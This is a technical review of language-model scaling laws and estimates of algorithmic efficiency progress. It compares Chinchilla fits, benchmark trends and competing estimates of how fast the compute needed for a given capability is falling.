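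The original fit had a flaw, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots on one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got different constants, and the original team confirmed the reason, which was that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants change the return on compute only a little:

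| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent on compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

Most of the loss is irreducible, so cutting the reducible part by about a third lowers the total only slightly. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, the formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92, an improvement of less than 3%.

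Even so, a difference of 0.05 can matter a great deal, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Suppose a model improves only on the last lines of calculations, which make up one token in a hundred, and the probability it gives the right answer there rises from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss has fallen by just 0.045.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

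Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a very different split, in which ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run length, so runs on less text performed worse than they could have. This contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text as budgets rise.

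The Chinchilla recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Besiroglu and colleagues got the same ratio from their corrected fit, whereas the original constants had implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15% from those implied by the models' stated dimensions. They redid the analysis with each plausible set of counts and got about 20 every time. They also distorted the counts deliberately. Adding a constant to every count, or reducing the counts of large models relative to small ones, made the best ratio vary with scale, but the main results held despite sizable errors.

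Developers now depart from the ratio deliberately. According to the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla 20 and Meta's Llama 3 8B about 1,875. A small model trained for a very long time costs less to run, and Marin Community's *About Delphi*, the documentation for a family of compute-optimal models, recommends considering one for heavy use. Under the formula with the re-estimated constants, Llama 3 8B used roughly five to six times the training compute needed to reach its loss, and it is about a quarter of the size of the compute-optimal model for that loss. Training this way yields less capability per unit of training compute but may still save the developer money overall.

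That price is only rough because the formula works least well at such lopsided ratios. It adds the two penalties as if they had nothing to do with each other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that size and data interact. They raised the sum of the penalties to a further power, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

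When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the main datasets, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. When fitted to small runs from Meta's own set and used to predict the loss of three much larger ones, the Chinchilla formula was off by 5.2% on average and the new formula by 0.7%. An error of 5% is serious because ten times the compute may improve the loss by only 3%.

The new formula also lowers the floor, E. On one dataset, E drops from 0.45 to 0.03, and the reducible loss shrinks by 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 25% under the old formula. On the other dataset, it shrinks by 21% instead of 31%. Both formulas fit nearly the same losses but divide them differently between a fixed floor and a slowly shrinking remainder, so neither describes a model that learns faster. Videau and colleagues say that their data cannot determine where the floor is, because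 no run came close enough to it. The figure of 30% therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

The same ambiguity makes long extrapolations risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute predicted to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the fitting programs had stopped before reaching the best fit. But on artificial data, where they could guarantee that both fits were within 1% of the best possible, the predictions still differed 75-fold.

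Particular forecasts can still succeed. The Delphi team reports scaling laws that held when extrapolated 300 times beyond the runs used to fit them. But one team's success doesn't show other teams which of their own curves to trust. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training setup and curve fitting could change a study's conclusions, and that many papers left out details needed to repeat the work. There is strong evidence that loss falls smoothly over the range researchers have measured, but much weaker evidence about how far it will fall after another two or three orders of magnitude of compute.

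### From lower loss to better performance

The Chinchilla model was a test of whether lower loss makes a model more useful. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The re-estimated formula gives a difference of only about 0.03 between their losses. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, though a few other changes, such as a better optimiser, probably contributed to the gain. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the subjects, the same on two and worse on four, including college mathematics and econometrics.

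A smooth fall in loss need not produce a smooth rise on any one task, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last:

| Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

Each time compute is multiplied by the same amount, the error rate falls by the same factor, but the number of completed tasks barely rises at first, then climbs quickly, then slows. Scores on multiple-choice tests also start out flat, because guessing already earns some points. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Some did worse than chance because they mishandled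 the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points.

The average loss can also hide which skills are improving. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that clean overall trends average over kinds of text on which models may improve at different rates. Performance on a task that depends on a rare kind of text can lag well behind the average.

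In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of models on six benchmarks. At each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. This upper boundary follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, it reaches 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

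Before post-training, individual models' scores tracked compute less closely, and some models scored below others that had used less compute. They were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but well short of it on mathematics and instruction-following. Pretraining compute is therefore a better predictor of what developers can get out of a model than of how the raw model performs. The boundary was fairly stable between model generations on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising at the same compute, a rise that Zhang and colleagues' curve could not have predicted from compute alone.

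### Whether the returns are good or bad

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to extra pretraining compute are extremely poor. The improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were easy to see, but by his figures each model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. He argues that in almost any other field, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would say that a method that kept needing such increases scales badly.

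Ord uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent to work out how much compute greater accuracy requires. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows that fast. Ord adds that under the Chinchilla results, where the loss cannot fall below a floor, the required compute rises faster than any power of accuracy.

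The 20th-power figure depends heavily on what is measured. Most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no learner could remove, so it seems unfair to count it against the method. On the Chinchilla exponents, halving only the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute. This is about the size of Ord's visible step, so each new GPT generation had enough extra compute to remove about half of the remaining avoidable error. That is a more favourable result than "a million times the compute to double accuracy", although compute still has to grow as roughly the sixth power of the improvement.

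One reply to Ord is that capability is naturally measured on a logarithmic scale, as in Sam Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. On many tests, a model's chance of success follows a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and Zhang and colleagues' boundaries have this shape. Psychologists use the same kind of curve to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a test question correctly. On this view, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of intelligence, so there are no diminishing returns to explain.

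The logarithmic scale describes benchmark results well, but it does not refute Ord's argument, because the next step takes just as much computation whether or not we call the steps equal. The width of the S-curves also depends partly on benchmark writers, who mix easy and hard questions so that a test will last. And if intelligence has no natural unit, we have no more reason to treat the logarithmic scale as the true one than Ord's reciprocal of the loss. The important question is whether the next step is worth 70 times as much computation, and neither scale can be used to answer it.

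Ord accepts that steep increases in compute might be worth paying for, because financial returns could grow much faster than any technical measure. In the invented example above, four halvings of the error rate turn a model that completes 2% of long tasks, and has little commercial value, into one that completes 78% and can replace a lot of paid work. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, also argues that progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Lu reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract count of the model's work that leaves out how hardware and software carry it out. A scaling law can therefore show that the next step needs 70 times the operations without showing what they will cost.

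The other reply is that costs fall fast enough to make the steps affordable. Ord objects that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the formula and leave the curve just as steep. That objection would be strong if the constant fell only once, but a threefold saving every year, the rate Epoch AI used in its estimate of the best run length, compounds to more than 200-fold in five years. Some improvements, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, also save more at larger scales, which does change the slope.

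GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3 and used 70 times as much compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year in that time, they improved about 20-fold, and the visible step between the two models reflected about 1,400 times as much effective compute. A company with a fixed budget could afford another step of that size about every five years if methods kept improving at that rate and chips delivered 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year. With cheaper chips alone, it would have to wait about 18 years.

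Falling costs would therefore sustain progress on a flat budget at a little over half the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, with rising budgets accounting for the rest of that pace. Ord is right that much of the industry's speed has come from exponential growth in spending, but progress would not stop if spending levelled off, as his critics correctly point out.

### When unique text runs short

All of this assumes developers can always find more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

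A developer that has run out of text can still put all its extra compute into a larger model. According to the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, this works surprisingly well at first. If Chinchilla's training text stays fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, compared with 34% if the text could grow too. The second tenfold increase cuts what remains by 18%, and the third by 10%. The part of the loss caused by limited text doesn't shrink, and it soon makes up nearly all of the reducible loss that is left.

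The developer can also train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla formula cannot describe this, because it does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two, using D for unique examples and T for all examples including repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and h measures how far training falls short of the ideal. The first two terms of h are the familiar penalties for a small model and for too little training. Repeating data reduces the second term just as fresh text would. The third term penalises overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. This term grows with model size, and only more unique data can reduce it.

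If the developer repeats the data without limit, the second term vanishes. A larger model then lowers the first term but raises the third, so there is a best size:

N* = (αa × D^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

Models larger than N* do worse, even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu saw this in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters. In tests of predictions at larger scales, their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases.

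There is less evidence for large language models. Bryant and Liu refitted five published sets of language-model runs, and only one included repeated text. Their formula implies that text eventually imposes a hard limit, but nobody has shown how close frontier models are to it. The formula also implies that, in the meantime, developers should collect less new data and repeat it more as new data become more expensive.

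A shortage of text may already have affected some models. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and its *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reports that pretraining had begun to disappoint. It notes that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not seem much better than models that had used far less compute. Most of the reports blamed a lack of decent text, but Redwood Research thought the public evidence fitted equally well with low returns on good text. It also suggested that developers had become better at picking the best documents, which would make any text they added next less valuable. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, which makes a general end to returns unlikely. There could still be a shortage of text that OpenAI has found a way around, for instance by having models write new training data.

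## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Software progress is the gain from better methods and data. Researchers usually express its speed as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Their central estimates of this factor for language models range from about 3 to about 60.

That difference compounds. Suppose a model takes $100 million of compute to train today and chip prices stay the same. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, matching the model after four years would cost about $1.2 million, compared with about $8 if it fell sixtyfold each year. The second figure is absurd, which suggests that the highest estimates reflect either a burst that cannot last or something other than general improvement in methods.

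### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model trained with about the same amount of compute. GPT-3 answered about 44% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, while gpt-oss-20b answered about 85%.

Calculating an annual rate from this requires an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have needed to score 85%. GPT-4 is a rough guide, since it scored 86% with about 70 times GPT-3's compute. A 70-fold saving over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b works out at 2.3 times a year. This is probably too low, because GPT-4 itself benefited from almost three years of better methods. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, cites an estimate of 2 to 5 times a year, based on the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. At the top of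 that range, GPT-3's methods would have needed more than 10^27 FLOP to score 85%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage. gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so it uses more inference compute than GPT-3 did. OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, whose compute is not counted in its total. The MMLU questions had also been on the internet for almost five years, so some may have been in its training data. Still, the two models come from the same company, are five years apart and used equal training compute, which makes this about as clean a comparison as public data allows.

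### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to use more than two models is to pick a level of capability and list every model that has reached it. Keep only those that used less training compute than any before them, then plot their compute against their release dates. If the least compute needed falls from F₁ to F₂ over t years, then

annual factor = (F₁/F₂)^(1/t)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance in image recognition. By 2019, it had fallen by a factor of 44. That is a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year.

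They thought their figures probably understated progress on the capabilities people cared about. They had seen larger gains in language processing, and faster ones over short periods in the games Go and Dota. Measuring progress against an old target also leaves out capabilities that the old methods could not have reached with any practical amount of compute. They argued that the efficiency gain for these new capabilities might be 100-fold or more.

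Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that Hernandez and Brown's estimated pace of progress could vary by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target is an easy or a hard performance threshold. An early network would have needed only a little extra compute to reach an easy threshold, so later improvements seem to save little. It would have needed far more to reach a hard one, so the same improvements seem to save much more.

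Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then fitted a separate line for each score threshold to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach it was falling. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement was about 60. After considering other evidence, he expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

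His lines vary widely. The flattest falls by a factor of about 2 a year and the steepest by a factor of 30,000, and each is based on between two and eight models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also got widely varying results when they combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and drew lines within narrow bands of it. Their estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and they trusted these estimates less than their main one.

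They also explain how a line can go wrong. It starts at the first model to reach a given level of performance, even if that model used far more compute than the best available methods required, as xAI's Grok 4 did. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would show the required compute falling fivefold a month, or about 240-million-fold a year, although AI training did not become five times as efficient in that month.

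Scher's comparison of two models from one developer is more convincing. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold per year. But it reasons at length and used so many more tokens that running it on the benchmarks cost more, which offset some of the saving in training.

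### Treating efficiency as a residual

The other approach uses all the models instead of only the cheapest. Ho, Denain and colleagues write a model's capability C as

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Suppose b rises by Δb over a year. A developer who wants the same capability as before can then reduce F until k × ln F has fallen by Δb, which gives

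annual factor = e^(Δb/k)

Nobody observes b directly. Researchers subtract the part of capability they attribute to compute and call the rest software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, economists' measure of productivity. In both cases, errors in measuring the inputs end up in the part credited to better methods.

The standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training tokens become more productive every year:

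L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is time in years, and p and q are the rates at which a parameter and a token gain value. According to Epoch AI, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. People usually round the 2.8 to 3.

The result is less certain than this interval suggests. Anson Ho now gives the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, after a recalculation with updated data that did not change the central estimate. According to the 2024 paper, its method also cannot distinguish better data from more efficient use of the same data, and researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating their models over the years.

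In their later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k, the rate at which capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute, from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained four models of different sizes by the same recipe, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b, the part of capability that does not depend on compute, rose by 0.297 a year. Together these estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

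Everything depends on k, and the three generations do not agree on it:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7–50 |

An error in k affects the estimate twice. If k is too low, compute seems to explain less of the progress, which leaves a larger residual. Each unit of that residual also converts into more compute, because the residual is divided by k. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

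They also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, and got 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. When they added the release date to the regression, they got 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. But compute and release date have risen together so closely that their effects are hard to separate with a regression. The same capability scores therefore give estimates of 2.7, 6, 10 and 20 times a year, depending on the method.

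### Three rates from one set of models

The largest recent study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It separates the effects of training compute, release period, developer and individual model on performance.

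The release period captures progress that the whole field shares. From the earliest third of the period to the latest third, this progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two thirds are about 20 months apart, so the rate of shared progress was a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to the 2024 estimate. On difficult mathematics problems, the increase between the two thirds was 11-fold.

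The same models give much higher rates if one tracks the least compute needed to pass a fixed score, here 15% after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, that compute fell 50-fold after January 2023, which is nearly 6-fold a year even if the fall took the full 27 months to the end of the data. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or more than 50-fold a year.

Scher's figure of 60 and the older figure of 3 need not conflict. A regression follows the typical model, while a line through the models that reach a given capability with the least compute follows the extremes, which move further from the typical model as more developers enter. This line also tends to pick up models whose compute has been underestimated, because they appear to have used the least.

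Models differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even after they adjusted for differences between developers and periods, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. The field would need three years to gain that much at the shared rate of progress.

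They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, where they estimate that the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Compute surely contributed a lot to frontier progress in those years, but probably less than 80 to 90%, because the 5,000-fold growth appears overstated. Their best early model is Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens using about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Their best late model is GPT-4.5, and a 5,000-fold increase would put it at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4 and more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 itself. Llama 2 70B was also not really at the frontier, since GPT-4 had come out four months earlier with about 25 times its compute.

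### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher separates two things that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Catch-up is often faster, because a follower knows the capability is achievable, may have learned how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

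Of the two rates, the catch-up rate matters more for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, because it determines how soon someone can build today's dangerous capability below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. To keep covering the same capabilities, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 after about two years at the low end and after seven months at the high end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on the 2024 study of pretraining.

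Post-training can make the estimates too low or too high. Studies that judge models by pretraining loss understate progress because they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. Benchmark studies include those gains but often leave out the compute used to produce them, which developers seldom publish, so newer models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth of the pretraining compute for the vast majority of models in his data, which would make this error small. He names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception, and the error will grow if other developers also start using a larger share of compute for post-training.

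Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's outputs, leaves a similar gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered it slightly, from 6 to 5 times a year. This doesn't settle how much distillation matters, because companies often don't disclose it and some of the supposedly undistilled models may have been distilled too. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models, and he is right when the question is how fast followers can catch up, since they will use whatever models they can access.

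Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals less than three months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such tuning could explain a little of the measured progress but not most of it.

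Zhang and colleagues compared successive periods, most of them only three months long, and found that attainable scores on four of six benchmarks hardly moved at a given pretraining compute. This is weak evidence against all but the very fastest of these estimates, because most of them imply only small gains over three months. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.3 in three months. On GPQA Diamond, where tenfold compute adds about 12 points, that would raise scores by one to two points, and even a tenfold annual fall would raise them by only three.

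### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Grok 4 and GPT-5 alone are enough to show that this is false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the assumption can bias the formula's estimates as well as add noise.

To keep the algebra short, he ignores the limit on model size and the floor on the loss, which leaves only the number of training tokens, D:

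ln L = constant − β × ln D − γ × t − β × ε

The coefficient γ measures how fast the loss falls with time at a fixed amount of data, so the rate of progress is γ/β. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for their date. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they have to leave it out. This biases the estimates because ε is related to D, since developers decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work.

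If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The bias reverses if developers with better methods use less data. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to use more, while xAI compensates with scale. Data then appears less useful than it is, which makes the estimate of β too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

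He simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When true progress was 45% a year, it appeared to be 16.5% if the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. He notes that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress. Its β is about 0.04, while the re-estimated Chinchilla formula has a β of 0.37. The Chinchilla figure comes from experiments that kept methods fixed, so hidden differences between developers cannot distort it. If the whole gap is bias, the study overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

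That factor applies to the growth rate, so it lengthens the halving time from 8 months to 72. Efficiency then grows about 12% a year instead of tripling. Anson Ho calls the objection to his paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The extreme figure of 12% a year is hard to believe. It implies that methods became only 1.8 times as efficient between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, when the apparent gain is 70 times or more. Reasoning, distillation and familiarity with the test questions might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Whitfill himself calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed their low β to the scale of the models in their data.

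Later studies avoid part of the problem. An estimate of k from the Llama families compares models built with the same recipe, and Mertens and colleagues allow each developer its own level of efficiency. But Meta's recipe may not represent the field, and a fixed developer effect doesn't account for a company whose methods improve faster than its competitors' during the period. Whitfill would prefer an experiment that assigns compute or methods at random. Failing that, he suggests looking for an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

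### What rate to believe

| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in compute per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8–5.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 times | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, residual | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
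| Ho, Denain and colleagues, lines | 38 benchmarks | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Scher, lines | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2–30,000 |

After reviewing most of this evidence in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated that software progress, including post-training, was cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He cautioned that his estimate could easily change. His argument for rapid progress is that quite different methods, each with its own faults, all show the compute needed falling severalfold a year.

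*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower figure from Dario Amodei, who guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in January 2025. As the head of Anthropic, he can see training runs that outsiders cannot, which gives his guess some weight, but he published no data with it. He also discussed reinforcement learning as a separate development, so his estimate and Anson Ho's 10x may not cover the same improvements.

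There is good evidence that the compute needed for a given capability fell several-fold each year up to 2025, but not for a more precise rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed this rate for a model of automated AI research. He found that sources disagreed about it by an order of magnitude, more than about any of his other inputs.

The rate may also have changed recently. The estimates in the table all come from models that predate February 2026, when, according to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster. If better software caused much of that acceleration, the compute needed for a given capability could fall much faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

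### How much of the progress is compute

On a logarithmic scale, growth in training compute and growth in efficiency add up to growth in effective compute. Compute's share of the total is

share = ln(compute growth) / [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, compute accounts for 1.61/(1.61 + 1.10), or 59%, of their combined growth, measured in natural logarithms. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, compute's share is 1.61/(1.61 + 2.30), or 41%.

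| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% | 30% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 41% |
| 5 times | 25 times | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% | 59% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% | 71% |

Whether compute or software has contributed more therefore depends on whether efficiency has grown by more or less than 5 times a year, and we can't tell which from the evidence. Scher's figure of 60 shouldn't be used in this comparison because it measures how fast followers catch up, while the figure of 5 is for the largest runs.

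The 2024 study also attributed 60 to 95% of the gains in language modelling since 2012 to additional compute and data. This is compatible with the table, because the largest training runs grew quickly over those years and a factor of 3 per year is at the slower end of the estimates for software.

The two growth rates are also linked, because software progress is estimated as the growth in effective compute that training compute doesn't explain. If training compute has grown more slowly than people think, software must have improved faster. For example, effective compute might grow 30-fold a year, with 5-fold growth from training compute and 6-fold from software. Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, more than three years after it, so compute grew less than 1.7-fold a year. A developer on that path would need to improve its efficiency about 18-fold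 a year to keep up with the 30-fold trend, and compute's share of the growth, measured on a log scale, would drop from 47% to 16%.

None of these percentages says what would happen if one of the two inputs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. With A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, this amounts to

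capability = T × min(A, T)

While A is below T, the formula is simply A times T, and the sum includes software's full contribution. But if compute stops growing, capability rises to T² and stays there, however much the algorithms improve.

The paper also suggests, more hopefully, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were preparing for large scale. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

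## Which improvements account for the falling compute requirement

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability had fallen tenfold every year in between, DeepSeek's methods would be almost a million times as efficient as OpenAI's. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives tenfold a year as his best guess, but he finds a factor of a million hard to believe because the two models have similar designs. He suggests two explanations: some methods save more compute in larger runs, and training data has improved.

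Researchers can test both ideas, because they can train old designs on old datasets again today.

### Retraining the old designs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both Transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It soon replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in language modelling. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context.

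In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs from scratch. They also ran ablations, in which they swapped single components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer for older equivalents and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute efficiency gain |
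|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights | SGD | AdamW | 1.87 |
| Where the network rescales its signals | after each block | before each block | 1.87 |
| How the model represents word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function inside each block | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Method of rescaling | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for the size of adjustments | several | several | under 1.05 |

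These gains are smaller than those reported in the papers that first proposed the components, and they do not multiply when combined. The team reverted the activation function, rescaling, word-order method and schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains in the table would make the modern version 3.4 times as efficient as the reverted one, but the fitted curves gave 1.3 times and individual training runs gave 2.7.

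Removing one part from a modern system exaggerates what that part contributed, because the parts no longer fit together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. Combining "compute multipliers" from separate tests will therefore overstate the total gain.

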